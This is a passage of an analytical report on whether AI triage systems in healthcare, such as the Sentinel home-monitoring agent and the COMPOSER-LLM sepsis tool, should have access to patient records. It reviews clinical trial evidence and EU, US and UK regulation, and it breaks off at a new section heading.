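A patient's record can supply facts that the patient leaves out and that a single measurement can't reveal. Trials of home monitoring for heart failure give a first idea of how much this helps. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the body, so patients may gain weight before they feel breathless. A doctor who learns of the weight gain in time can adjust the patient's medicines and perhaps prevent a hospital stay.

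### What heart-failure monitoring has shown

The Tele-HF trial tested a simple version. Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010), in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, asked 826 Americans with heart failure who had recently been in hospital to phone an automated system every day and enter their weight and symptoms on the keypad. Worrying answers raised an alert, which staff at the patient's cardiology practice had to follow up. Each patient generated an average of 35 alerts over six months. In that time, 52.3% of these patients died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5% of patients who had usual care.

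BEAT-HF, a later trial at six Californian medical centres, gave staff more information about each patient. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016) had call-centre nurses check daily weights, blood pressures, pulses and symptoms from 715 patients. The nurses could see each patient's medical history and medicines, and phoned the patient when a reading crossed a fixed limit. Within 180 days, 50.8% of the monitored patients had returned to hospital, compared with 49.2% of the others.

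Remote monitoring reduced deaths among patients with heart failure in a German trial, TIM-HF2. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) compared 765 monitored patients with 773 who had usual care. The monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure, oxygen level and a heart tracing to a centre in Berlin every day. Doctors were on duty there day and night and could change a patient's medicines or arrange a hospital admission themselves. Monitored patients died at a rate of 7.9 per 100 patient-years, compared with 11.3 for the others. The hazard ratio was 0.70 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), meaning a 30% lower risk of death. This is about one fewer death for every 29 patients monitored for a year.

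Staff's knowledge of the patient may not explain why TIM-HF2 worked, because staff in earlier trials that failed had such knowledge too. The BEAT-HF nurses knew the patients' medical histories and medicines. In Tele-HF, the patients' own cardiologists reviewed the alerts and responded by adjusting medicines and arranging visits. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this knowledge did matter, and attributes the earlier failures partly to readings that staff assessed without knowing the patient's medicines, other illnesses, usual values or trends.

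The first two trials had other weaknesses. In Tele-HF, 14% of patients never phoned the system, and by the last week only 55% of the rest were phoning at least three times a week. BEAT-HF patients sent data on about half the days. Ong and colleagues add that weight is a poor guide to pressure inside the heart, so even complete weight data might not give enough warning. The BEAT-HF nurses also worked separately from the practices treating the patients and had to pass any concern on to the patient's doctor.

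TIM-HF2 changed too many things at once to show which of them saved lives. Patients had monthly phone calls with a nurse, and a blood test every three months helped to sort them into high and low risk. The centre also shared an electronic file with each patient's own doctors. Round-the-clock doctors can't be the whole explanation, because the same team's earlier trial had them too and did not reduce deaths. According to Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues (2024), in *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, TIM-HF2 selected the kind of patients who, in an analysis of the earlier trial, seemed most likely to benefit. All of them had been in hospital for heart failure in the past year, and none had major depression.

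Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research found the TIM-HF2 results persuasive. But in *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, it points out that the trial gave little detail about usual care, and that a service with so many doctors and nurses is likely to be expensive.

Results also conflict for implanted heart devices, which can send data without effort from the patient. Spethmann and colleagues describe a trial of 664 patients in which 3.0% of the monitored group died, compared with 8.2% of the others. But *Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices*, a trial of 1,650 English patients with formal rules for following up the data, found no benefit (hazard ratio 1.01 for death or an unplanned cardiovascular admission). *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 trials without implants, also found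 inconsistent results. Patient context may well have helped in TIM-HF2, but BEAT-HF is good evidence that giving nurses the record is not enough.

### An agent that looks up the record for every reading

Few health services could pay doctors to check every home reading against the patient's history. AnsibleHealth, an American company that monitors chronically ill patients at home, built a triage agent called Sentinel to do the checking. Kim and colleagues describe how it works and test it on past readings.

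Sentinel starts with one reading from a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen clip or a set of scales. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then always makes five look-ups, which cover the patient's age and sex, diagnoses, medicines, recent visits and past readings. It chooses among 16 other tools based on what it has already found, including ones that search doctors' notes, read about recent phone calls with the patient or find summaries of care elsewhere. It averaged ten look-ups per reading, with 8.7 for readings it judged harmless and 14.2 for emergencies.

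The model then assigns one of four levels: "emergency" (someone should contact the patient within an hour), "urgent" (contact within 24 hours), "monitor" (review within two weeks) or "not an issue". The whole process typically took a minute and a half and cost 34 cents.

The test used 500 readings that 340 patients had sent on a single weekday in 2026. The patients were 70 years old on average, and half had at least 19 diagnoses on record. Sentinel could see only what was in the record at the time of the reading. Three clinicians from a panel of six rated each reading, and the majority view became the reference label. The researchers excluded 33 readings on which all three clinicians disagreed. Of the remaining 467, the clinicians rated 104 as urgent or an emergency.

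Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with two simpler systems. One used fixed thresholds, drawn from guidelines and rules of thumb for heart failure. The other used personal limits, based on the average and variation of the patient's readings over the past 30 days.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Patients' readings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 88.5% | 85.7% | 63.9% | 12 | 52 |
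| Fixed thresholds | 98.1% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 2 | 148 |
| Personal limits | 18.3% | 93.9% | 46.3% | 85 | 22 |

The personal limits did badly because many of these patients are usually unwell. Suppose a man's systolic blood pressure has averaged 180 for a month and usually varies by 10 either way. A new reading of 185 is within that range, so it sets off no alert, although a clinician might want to treat it the same day. A patient's usual values help to explain a reading, but they may not be safe. A system that used this one kind of patient context missed far more urgent readings than the fixed thresholds did. Tighter limits would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

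Sentinel has a lower total penalty than fixed thresholds only if a missed reading counts as much as fewer than about ten false alarms. If it counts as much as 25, as in the fever example, Sentinel's 52 false alarms and 12 missed readings give a total of 52 + 25 × 12 = 352, while the thresholds' 148 false alarms and 2 missed readings give 148 + 25 × 2 = 198.

That calculation assumes that staff act on every alert. The fixed thresholds flagged 250 of the 467 readings, and few teams could respond promptly to more than half of the readings they receive. If staff acted on all of Sentinel's alerts, they would have to act on at least nine in ten of the thresholds' true alerts for the thresholds to get help to more patients.

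Sentinel also separated emergencies from less serious readings better than the thresholds did. It rated 23 of the 24 emergencies as emergencies, along with 33 other readings. The thresholds flagged all 24 but gave them the same alert level as 226 less serious readings, so staff would not have known whom to call first.

### A weight of 72.05 kilograms

One of the readings was a weight of 72.05 kg, which is not concerning by itself. Sentinel found that it belonged to an 87-year-old woman who took diuretics, drugs that help the body remove fluid, and who had left hospital the day before. Her recent weights had been between 66.75 and 68.8 kg, so she had gained at least 3.25 kg in about two days. Sentinel calculated a gain of more than 5 kg because it started from the lowest of those weights. Her oxygen level was also below its usual range, and her blood pressure was above its recent range. Sentinel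 rated the reading as urgent.

Most of the clinicians had rated it "not an issue", although they too could open a chart of her past readings, her diagnoses, her hospital stays and her notes. A typical rating took between 7 and 28 seconds, depending on the clinician, so a busy reader could easily miss a hospital discharge or a sudden rise on a chart. Two physicians who later reviewed the case thought it at least urgent, and one considered it an emergency. A weight means little without the patient's record, but clinicians may still overlook what matters in that record.

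The physicians who reviewed the case had read Sentinel's reasoning first, which may have influenced them. The same problem affects the study's claim that Sentinel's most extreme escalations were nearly all defensible. The two physicians reviewed 17 of the 105 readings that Sentinel rated more serious than the clinicians did, and after discussion they counted none as true over-triage. No similar review covered the 38 readings that Sentinel rated less serious, where a mistake could have left a patient without help.

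The reference labels are also uncertain, because any two clinicians gave a reading the same level only 60% of the time. All six clinicians co-wrote the paper and work with the company that makes Sentinel, although they rated the readings without seeing Sentinel's answers. The study used past data, so it can't show whether patients would do better with Sentinel.

Kim and colleagues did not run the same model without the record, so the study can't separate the effect of the patient's history from that of the language model. Sentinel has both, and the fixed thresholds have neither. The record probably matters most for weights, which made up 77 of the 500 readings and are almost impossible to interpret without earlier ones. It may matter less for a blood pressure of 202/95, which would alarm most clinicians whatever the patient's history.

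### Adding doctors' notes to a sepsis score

A study from San Diego comes closer to testing the effect of access alone. The COMPOSER sepsis score uses vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines, but not doctors' notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to read those notes when the score is uncertain.

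If the score is above 0.75, the system raises an alert without reading any notes. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, the open model Mixtral searches the notes for about 50 signs, such as fever, chest pain or a positive flu test. A calculator then uses the signs Mixtral finds to rank 19 conditions, including sepsis and others that resemble it, such as a blood clot in the lung or worsening heart failure. The system raises an alert if sepsis ranks in the top five and Mixtral has found a suspected bacterial infection in the notes.

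The researchers tested several ways of using the notes on emergency patients whose score had passed 0.5 at least once.

| Method | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER score, no notes | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| Notes, with the model asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Notes, with a calculator for sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% |
| Notes, with a calculator that compares 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% |

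With the best method, false alarms fell from more than three for every true alert to fewer than one, and the system caught almost as many patients. The methods in the last three rows all used the same model and notes, but when the researchers just asked the model whether the patient had sepsis, the system caught fewer than half as many cases. A hospital that gives a language model access to notes could therefore end up with a better system or a much worse one, depending on what it asks the model to do with them.

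The 52.9% figure is probably too high. The scoring counted a patient without sepsis as a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first among the 19 conditions, but staff would get an alert if it ranked anywhere in the top five. The comparison with the first row also doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because the score alone used a single cut-off of 0.6.

Some of the improvement may also come from label leakage, because notes such as "possible pneumonia, consider antibiotics" contain doctors' own suspicions. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by making predictions only for patients who had not yet received antibiotics. Two physicians reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The researchers conclude that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert. But if the suspicion was already in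 the chart, staff may have learned little from the alert.

The results held up in a later test on 754 patients, with a positive predictive value of 58.2% and a sensitivity of 70.8%. Staff never saw the alerts during that test, so nobody knows yet whether they would help patients.

Waiting for notes also takes time, because the model can't contribute until somebody has started to write them. In the first test, patients with sepsis typically met the definition about three hours after they arrived. In the later test, the system read unfinished notes to shorten the wait.

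Evidence on access from other kinds of triage is more limited. Removing the records from Gatto and colleagues' paired messages hardly changed the models' overall accuracy. Sax and colleagues found more under-triage in patients from outside the health plan, but this may have causes other than a shorter history.

### What happens to everyone else in the queue?

*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) tests AI triage with access to patient history in a simulation of 368 invented outpatients at an Indian hospital. With that history, the system found about 12 more critical patients per session than the symptoms alone had indicated. In one example, a 55-year-old woman has minor bruising and bleeding, but her record lists warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, so the bruising could be a sign of a serious haemorrhage.

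The study can't show how often a record would help in practice, because it gave all 120 patients with records mild symptoms and a history that made them urgent. Most of its results also come from a statistical imitation of the language model. Its finding about waiting times is more useful. The system raised patients' priority because of their history and because they might have got worse while waiting, which together enlarged the high-urgency group from 36 patients to about 178. Patients in that group then waited 52 minutes on average, compared with one minute under fixed rules.

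Most of those changes came from the simulated worsening, so the record caused only a small part of the delay. But a hospital with six doctors can't see more patients just because software marks more of them as urgent. Every patient who moves up the queue makes someone else wait longer, with no benefit if the move was due to an error in the record.

### Old entries and missing ones

The calculation for the 1,000 fever messages assumed that the record was always right about chemotherapy. Real records list treatments that ended long ago and omit treatments given elsewhere, and one of these errors does much more harm than the other.

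Suppose the clinic flags everyone whose record lists current chemotherapy. In one version, it also flags 50 people whose records still list chemotherapy they finished years ago, and who now have the same 2% risk as the other patients. In another, it doesn't flag ten of the 50 people who are having chemotherapy, because a different hospital treats them and their records don't list it. As before, one missed patient counts the same as 25 false alarms.

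| Record | Patients flagged | False alarms | Urgent patients missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 | 19 | 505 |
| 50 outdated entries | 100 | 79 | 18 | 529 |
| 10 missing entries | 40 | 24 | 23 | 599 |
| No record, so everyone is flagged | 1,000 | 961 | 0 | 961 |

Even with these errors, having the record is much better on average than not having it. Half of the chemotherapy entries in the second row are wrong, but they add only 24 to the total. The ten missing entries add 94, so each adds about 20 times as much as an outdated one. Four of the ten patients with missing entries need urgent care, and they would have been safer if the clinic had no records, because it would then have flagged everyone.

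The harm comes from treating missing data as normal. Software can avoid some of it by distinguishing "no chemotherapy" from "no information", much as the original COMPOSER gives no score when important data are missing. But if another hospital gives the chemotherapy, the clinic's own record may look complete without mentioning it. Sentinel uses records shared between hospitals, which should make such gaps less common. Asking patients would also find nine of the ten, if 90% of chemotherapy patients say yes when asked, as assumed earlier.

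Outdated entries do little harm in this example because they make the software more cautious. A wrong entry that makes a patient seem safer can be as dangerous as a missing one. For example, it could lead the software to score a pneumonia patient on NEWS2's second oxygen scale and halve his total score.

### Too much history

A correct record can also mislead. Sentinel sometimes escalated a normal reading, such as a blood pressure of 121/75, because the patient's pressure had swung widely in the past. Kim and colleagues used two language models, one of them the model Sentinel runs on, to sort the 105 readings that Sentinel had rated higher than the clinicians did. The most common reason, in 25 cases, was large swings in blood pressure. In about 15 others, the reason was that nobody had contacted the patient for weeks, although Sentinel's instructions ruled out escalating for that alone. Some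 of these escalations may have been right, since a patient with unstable blood pressure can be at risk between normal readings. But frequent alerts about normal readings could cause alarm fatigue.

Long records also make it harder to find the facts that matter. One patient in the Sentinel study had 399 documented conditions. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so "no fever" may reappear in Wednesday's note although it was true only on Monday. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* warns that such repetition can lead software to give a fact too much weight. COMPOSER-LLM reduces the problem by retrieving only the five passages most relevant to each sign, but this could leave out a later passage that corrects an earlier one.

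Extra detail can distract a model even when all of it is true and recent. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case, the models recommended emergency care more often after a very short message than after a full description. That experiment varied the details of the attack, not the patient's history, so it shows only that records could cause a similar problem.

### Judgements about the patient

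Notes contain opinions as well as facts. Sentinel rated a blood pressure of 202/95 as an emergency partly because of the patient's "documented medication non-adherence", meaning that they did not take their medicines as prescribed. Here the phrase made the rating more cautious, and the clinicians agreed that it was an emergency. The same phrase might lead another model to treat high readings as normal for this patient and not urgent. The phrase may also be unfair, for example if the patient stopped a medicine because they couldn't afford it.

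If clinicians take some groups of patients less seriously, software that reads the clinicians' notes can repeat the error. Sax and colleagues found that nurses under-triaged Black patients more often than White patients with similar vital signs and histories. If a nurse set a patient's triage level too low on an earlier visit, a triage agent that looks it up could treat it as evidence that the patient tends to exaggerate or is usually well. Access to more of the record would then make under-triage more likely for the patients who already experience it more often.

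Kim and colleagues did not check whether Sentinel's accuracy differed by age, sex or race. Researchers could test for this kind of bias by removing judgemental phrases and past triage levels from a set of records, running the same model on the original and edited records, and comparing the urgency it assigns to each group of patients.

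## What do current laws and standards require?

The company that builds a triage agent and the clinic that buys it largely decide whether the agent can look up a patient's record. Laws on AI, medical devices and privacy limit their choices, and several changed in 2026.

Suppose a clinic buys an AI agent to sort its inbox. The agent reads each patient's message, marks it "emergency", "today" or "routine", and moves the most urgent to the top for staff to answer. It receives only the message unless the clinic connects it to the patient records. A more independent version also replies to patients and tells some that they don't need an appointment.

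### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including software that ranks emergency calls and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that ranks patients in an emergency department clearly fits. The inbox agent may not, because the Act does not define the phrase and most messages to a clinic are not emergencies. A regulator could argue that the agent does fit, because its most important job is finding the few emergencies.

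The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict something about a person's health, which the inbox agent probably does with or without the patient's record. A vendor who claims the exemption because staff read every message would therefore probably not qualify.

Medical device law can also make an AI system high-risk. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. If the inbox agent is a medical device, it is almost certainly high-risk,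 even if its work does not count as emergency triage.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product laws such as the one on medical devices. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

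Four of the postponed duties concern the information available to the agent, or what staff know about the agent. Under the Act, the clinic is the "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developer | Use training and test data that are relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete for the purpose |
| 13 | Developer | Tell deployers the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, what input data it needs |
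| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that staff can understand its limits and override it |
| 26(4) | Deployer | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose |

Article 26(4) seems to come closest to requiring patient context, but it probably would not require the clinic to connect the records. It requires input data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". A patient's message is plainly relevant to how urgent the problem is. The clinic would breach the requirement for representative data if, for example, it used an agent designed for adults on messages about children, but the article does not require enough information to judge each patient correctly. Article 10 uses the word "complete", but it covers the data used to build and test the system.

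The developer's instructions could make the duty stricter, because Article 26 separately requires deployers to follow them. If the instructions list the patient's current medicines as a required input, a clinic that supplies only the message is not complying with them. If they require only the message, the clinic has complied. The developer has a commercial reason to require little, since an agent that needs no connection to the records is easier to sell and install.

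Human oversight under Article 14 has a similar gap. Staff may be free to move any message up the queue, but a nurse who sees only "I have a fever and feel tired" has no more information about the patient than the agent had. The nurse would have to open the record or recognise the patient's name to see that the message was ranked too low.

Since August 2026, European rules have required an agent that talks to patients to make clear that it is an AI. If the inbox agent is a medical device, the rules also require its manufacturer to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as possible, and provide clinical evidence that it works for its stated purpose. A new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient could argue that an agent that couldn't see their medicines was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court would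 have to decide whether that made it defective.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission switch off particular AI Act requirements where product law already protects people equally well. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, so fewer duties could apply to the inbox agent in 2028 than the table lists.

### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the law firm Cooley reviews in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely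 mainly on the software.

The inbox agent meets the first condition if it reads only text, but it would probably fail that condition if it also assessed a patient's photograph of a rash. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on how the FDA interprets them, and the agency revised its guidance on 6 January 2026.

Under the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance, software generally failed the third condition if it gave a single recommendation instead of several options, or if it supported a time-critical decision. An agent that marks a message "emergency" does both. The new version no longer treats urgency as a reason to fail that condition, according to the National Law Review. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA also removed its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, from the same part of the guidance. The agency now says it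 will generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the FDA will continue to oversee software that gives a single recommendation if, for example, it predicts the risk of a time-critical event. The article also notes that the FDA gives examples of "clinically appropriate" but doesn't define the term. The inbox agent seems to make the kind of prediction the FDA still wants to oversee when it marks a message about chest pain as an emergency, but it may not when it marks a question about a mild rash as routine. Because the same agent does both, a cautious manufacturer would treat it as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS)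 Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental change.

The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation gives manufacturers some reason to reveal missing patient context. In the 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that software identify the inputs it needs and show clinicians any that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. An inbox agent that followed this advice might display "routine; medicines not available" beside the fever message, so a nurse who saw it would know to check the patient's medicines. But this is a recommendation for manufacturers seeking the exemption, and it does not require them to obtain the medicines list.

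The more independent agent, which replies to patients, cannot use the exemption because Congress limited it to software for health professionals. However, in a separate policy on software and mobile apps, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend a type of health facility. A simple symptom checker can therefore reach patients with little federal review, even if it has no access to their records. A language model that holds an open-ended conversation and tells a patient to stay at home is harder to fit into that policy.

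If the FDA treats the agent as a device, the manufacturer has to show that, for its stated use, the agent is either reasonably safe and effective or substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Reviewers could ask how the agent performs when a patient leaves out something important. No general FDA rule requires the agent to have a record of the patient's diagnoses or medicines.

### A disclosure rule with three weeks left

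Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the medical-records software that American hospitals and clinics use. Its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) set new criteria for decision-support tools supplied with that software. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its intended patients, its known risks, the data used to develop it and how well it performed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises this requirement.

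Developers also had to describe the tool's input features, or at least state whether it used certain facts such as race, language, age or social circumstances. HTI-1 did not require them to list every medical fact the tool lacked. It covered the inbox agent only if the agent came with certified records software, so a clinic that bought the same agent from an independent start-up had no right to this information.

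On 26 October 2026, ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that removes both the 31 facts and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justified the plan partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a reasonable objection to paperwork that few clinicians read, but a hospital's technical staff could still have used the list when choosing between products.

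ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the HTI-5 final rule removed 14 and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The final rule kept the proposed cuts to AI disclosure requirements. It takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, so the HTI-1 duties remain law for about three more weeks.

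The same rule could make patient context easier to obtain. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants certified software to rely on standard connections through which other programs can request patient data. It hopes to widen the range of data available and mentions a newer protocol for supplying context to language models. A start-up's inbox agent might then connect to the records of many clinics without custom work for each one. American policy is making it easier for an agent to get the record while dropping the duty to tell clinics how the agent was developed and tested.

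### The United Kingdom

England has two mandatory clinical safety standards for software used in NHS care. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Each manufacturer and organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a log of hazards, rate how likely and how severe each one is, and write a safety case that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

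For the inbox agent, the log might include this hazard: "A patient on chemotherapy reports a fever without mentioning treatment, and the agent marks the message as routine." The severity is high because the patient could die. The manufacturer might reduce the risk by connecting the agent to the medicines record, having it ask about cancer treatment, or requiring staff to read every message about a fever within an hour. Any of these could be acceptable, so the standard does not require access to the record.

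DCB0160 requires the clinic to repeat the hazard analysis for its own circumstances, which gives it a reason to notice gaps before it switches the agent on. For example, the manufacturer may have assumed that the medicines record is complete, while the clinic knows that the local hospital prescribes chemotherapy on a separate system. The quality of the analysis depends heavily on who does it. The standards contain no list of triage hazards, so a safety officer who does not think of chemotherapy patients will miss that hazard.

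The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Software that uses a patient's information to suggest how urgently they need care usually counts as a device, but software that sorts messages into "prescriptions" and "appointments" usually does not. British device law is based on older EU directives, under which much standalone software falls into the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers of those products certify their own compliance. The MHRA has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

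In the UK, as in the EU and the US, the manufacturer's statement of purpose matters a great deal. MHRA guidance asks manufacturers to specify what the software does, which patients it is for, who will use it and in what setting. A statement such as "Sorts messages from adults in general practice" would leave it unclear whether the software is meant for chemotherapy patients. "Not for patients with weakened immune systems" would be clearer, but an agent without access to the patient's record could not tell which patients to exclude.

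### How much of the record does privacy law allow?

The data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely kept, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. The British data protection regulator explains "adequate" as enough to fulfil that purpose properly. Clinics sometimes treat privacy law as a reason to give software as little information as possible, but giving an agent too little to do its job can breach this principle, as can giving it too much.

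The GDPR permits the use of health data to provide care, under a duty of confidentiality. For the fever message, the clinic could easily justify access to current medicines, recent diagnoses and the latest blood count, but would struggle to justify access to notes from marriage counselling 20 years ago. Nobody knows which facts will matter until the message arrives, so an agent like Sentinel, which opens most parts of the record only as the case requires, fits the law better than one that loads everything.

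The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The version of the inbox agent that tells patients they need no appointment could fall under this rule, and decisions based on health data face tighter limits. The version that only sorts messages might also fall under it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can be such a decision if others rely heavily on it. If "routine" messages wait three days and nobody looks at them sooner, the agent has in effect decided how long those patients wait. The UK has since relaxed its version of this rule but kept stricter limits for health data.

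Privacy law can also hinder tests for bias, because a clinic needs to know patients' ethnicity to find out whether the agent under-triages some groups more often. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus lets both developers and deployers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary.

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has a "minimum necessary" rule that requires clinics, hospitals and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to use and share no more patient information than a task needs. The rule does not apply when a provider requests information for treatment or when someone discloses it to a provider for treatment. For example, if a clinic asks a hospital for a patient's chemotherapy dates to treat them, the rule doesn't limit the request or the hospital's reply.

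HIPAA allows the inbox agent to use the record, but the exception covers requests and disclosures, not use inside the clinic. The clinic must therefore still decide which roles need which parts of the record. It can give a doctor the whole record if it can justify that, and it could make a similar case for the agent. It also needs a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the data.

The US government published changes to HIPAA on 19 November 2026. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that providers must answer patients' requests for their own records within 15 days instead of 30. Providers have until mid-July 2027 to comply. The rule also supports transfers to health apps that patients choose, which could give a consumer chatbot some of the context that its users leave out. Fifteen days is far too long for someone with a fever, so the transfers help only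 patients who connected the app before they fell ill.

The original 2021 proposal for these changes included another exception to the minimum necessary rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) describes it as covering disclosures that involve health plans, for care coordination and case management. This exception would matter to an insurer that runs a triage line. It would make little difference to the clinic's own inbox agent, because the treatment exception already covers requests to other providers.

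Since 2015, a law in England has required health and social care organisations to share information about a patient with staff and other providers involved in the patient's care, when this is likely to help and is in the patient's interests. A patient can object. The duty is to inform the people who provide care, so it does not clearly require a clinic to connect its software to patient records. But the duty makes it hard for a clinic to argue that confidentiality required it to withhold a medicines list from the nurse who reads the inbox.

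### Which rules come closest to requiring patient context?

None of these laws or standards lists the facts a triage system must have before it ranks a patient. The closest provisions are general duties, and only some of them bind the clinic or its vendor today.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bind the inbox agent's developer or clinic in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(4) | Relevant input data | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
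| GDPR, data minimisation | Adequate data for the purpose | Yes |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Showing clinicians which inputs are missing | No; a recommendation |
| HTI-1 | Disclosing some of the inputs | Until 27 December, if the agent comes with certified records software |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Finding and controlling hazards, including missing facts | Yes, in NHS care in England |

The GDPR has the strongest wording. Suppose the clinic says its purpose is to put the most urgent patients first. In the earlier example, 1,000 people send the same fever message, and the agent cannot tell which 50 are on chemotherapy, although the clinic's computers hold that information. A patient harmed by a delay could plausibly argue that the agent's data were inadequate. The clinic could reply that the agent only suggests an order and that staff check the record when they read each message. That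 reply is convincing if staff read every message within an hour, but much weaker if routine messages wait until Thursday.

A vendor can also weaken the argument by describing a more modest purpose. If it sells the agent as a tool that "groups messages by the symptoms they mention", the words of the message are adequate for that purpose. The AI Act and device law also start from the developer's stated purpose, so the same description would lower their standard too. It would help the vendor less under DCB0160, because the clinic has to consider how its staff will actually use the agent. If they answer messages in the order the agent suggests, a low ranking can delay urgent care regardless of how the vendor describes the agent, and the clinic must record and control that hazard.

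## What access to patient context should oversight require?

A regulator, an accreditor or a clinic's own safety committee could go further than current law by setting a context-access requirement, a rule on what patient information a triage system must be able to obtain or must do without.

Voluntary guidance has so far not specified what an AI tool must know about a patient. In September 2025 the Joint Commission published advice on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and AI developers. Its seven elements include privacy, monitoring and staff training (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*), but none concerns patient context. The Joint Commission has also certified hospitals for responsible use of AI since June 2026, but the certification does not cover the AI products themselves (Becker's Hospital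 Review, *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026*, 2026).

CHAI (2026) came closer in July with a guide to AI agents, which covers how agents should pass on patient context and when they should stop and call a person. CHAI also published a set of tests, but its own map of them has no measures yet for how agents obtain and interpret health data or hand information over. One of the gaps it lists is "silent context truncation", in which an agent drops part of a record without telling anyone.

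### A minimum set of facts

The most direct rule would list the facts a system must obtain for each use. For a home weight reading, the list might include recent weights, diuretics and the date of the last hospital stay. For a message about a fever, it might include cancer treatment and medicines that suppress the immune system.

Sentinel, the home-monitoring agent, always made the same five look-ups, although no rule required a minimum set. But in Kim and colleagues' test, it opened a summary of care from other providers for only 29% of readings. A legal minimum limited to those five look-ups would leave out these summaries, which may be the only record it can access of chemotherapy given at another hospital.

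At Sentinel's typical 34 cents per case, look-ups for 1,000 messages would cost about $340. Connecting an agent to the records probably costs a clinic far more. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) found that some online consultation tools can't collect the information staff need (*Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools*, 2024).

A list doesn't ensure that an agent uses the facts it receives. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which models received an emergency triage conversation in stages and chose an urgency level at each one. The models fixed on the patient's main complaint and failed to use what came later. A vendor could obey the list and still sell an agent that ignores the medicines it has looked up.

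### Telling staff what is missing

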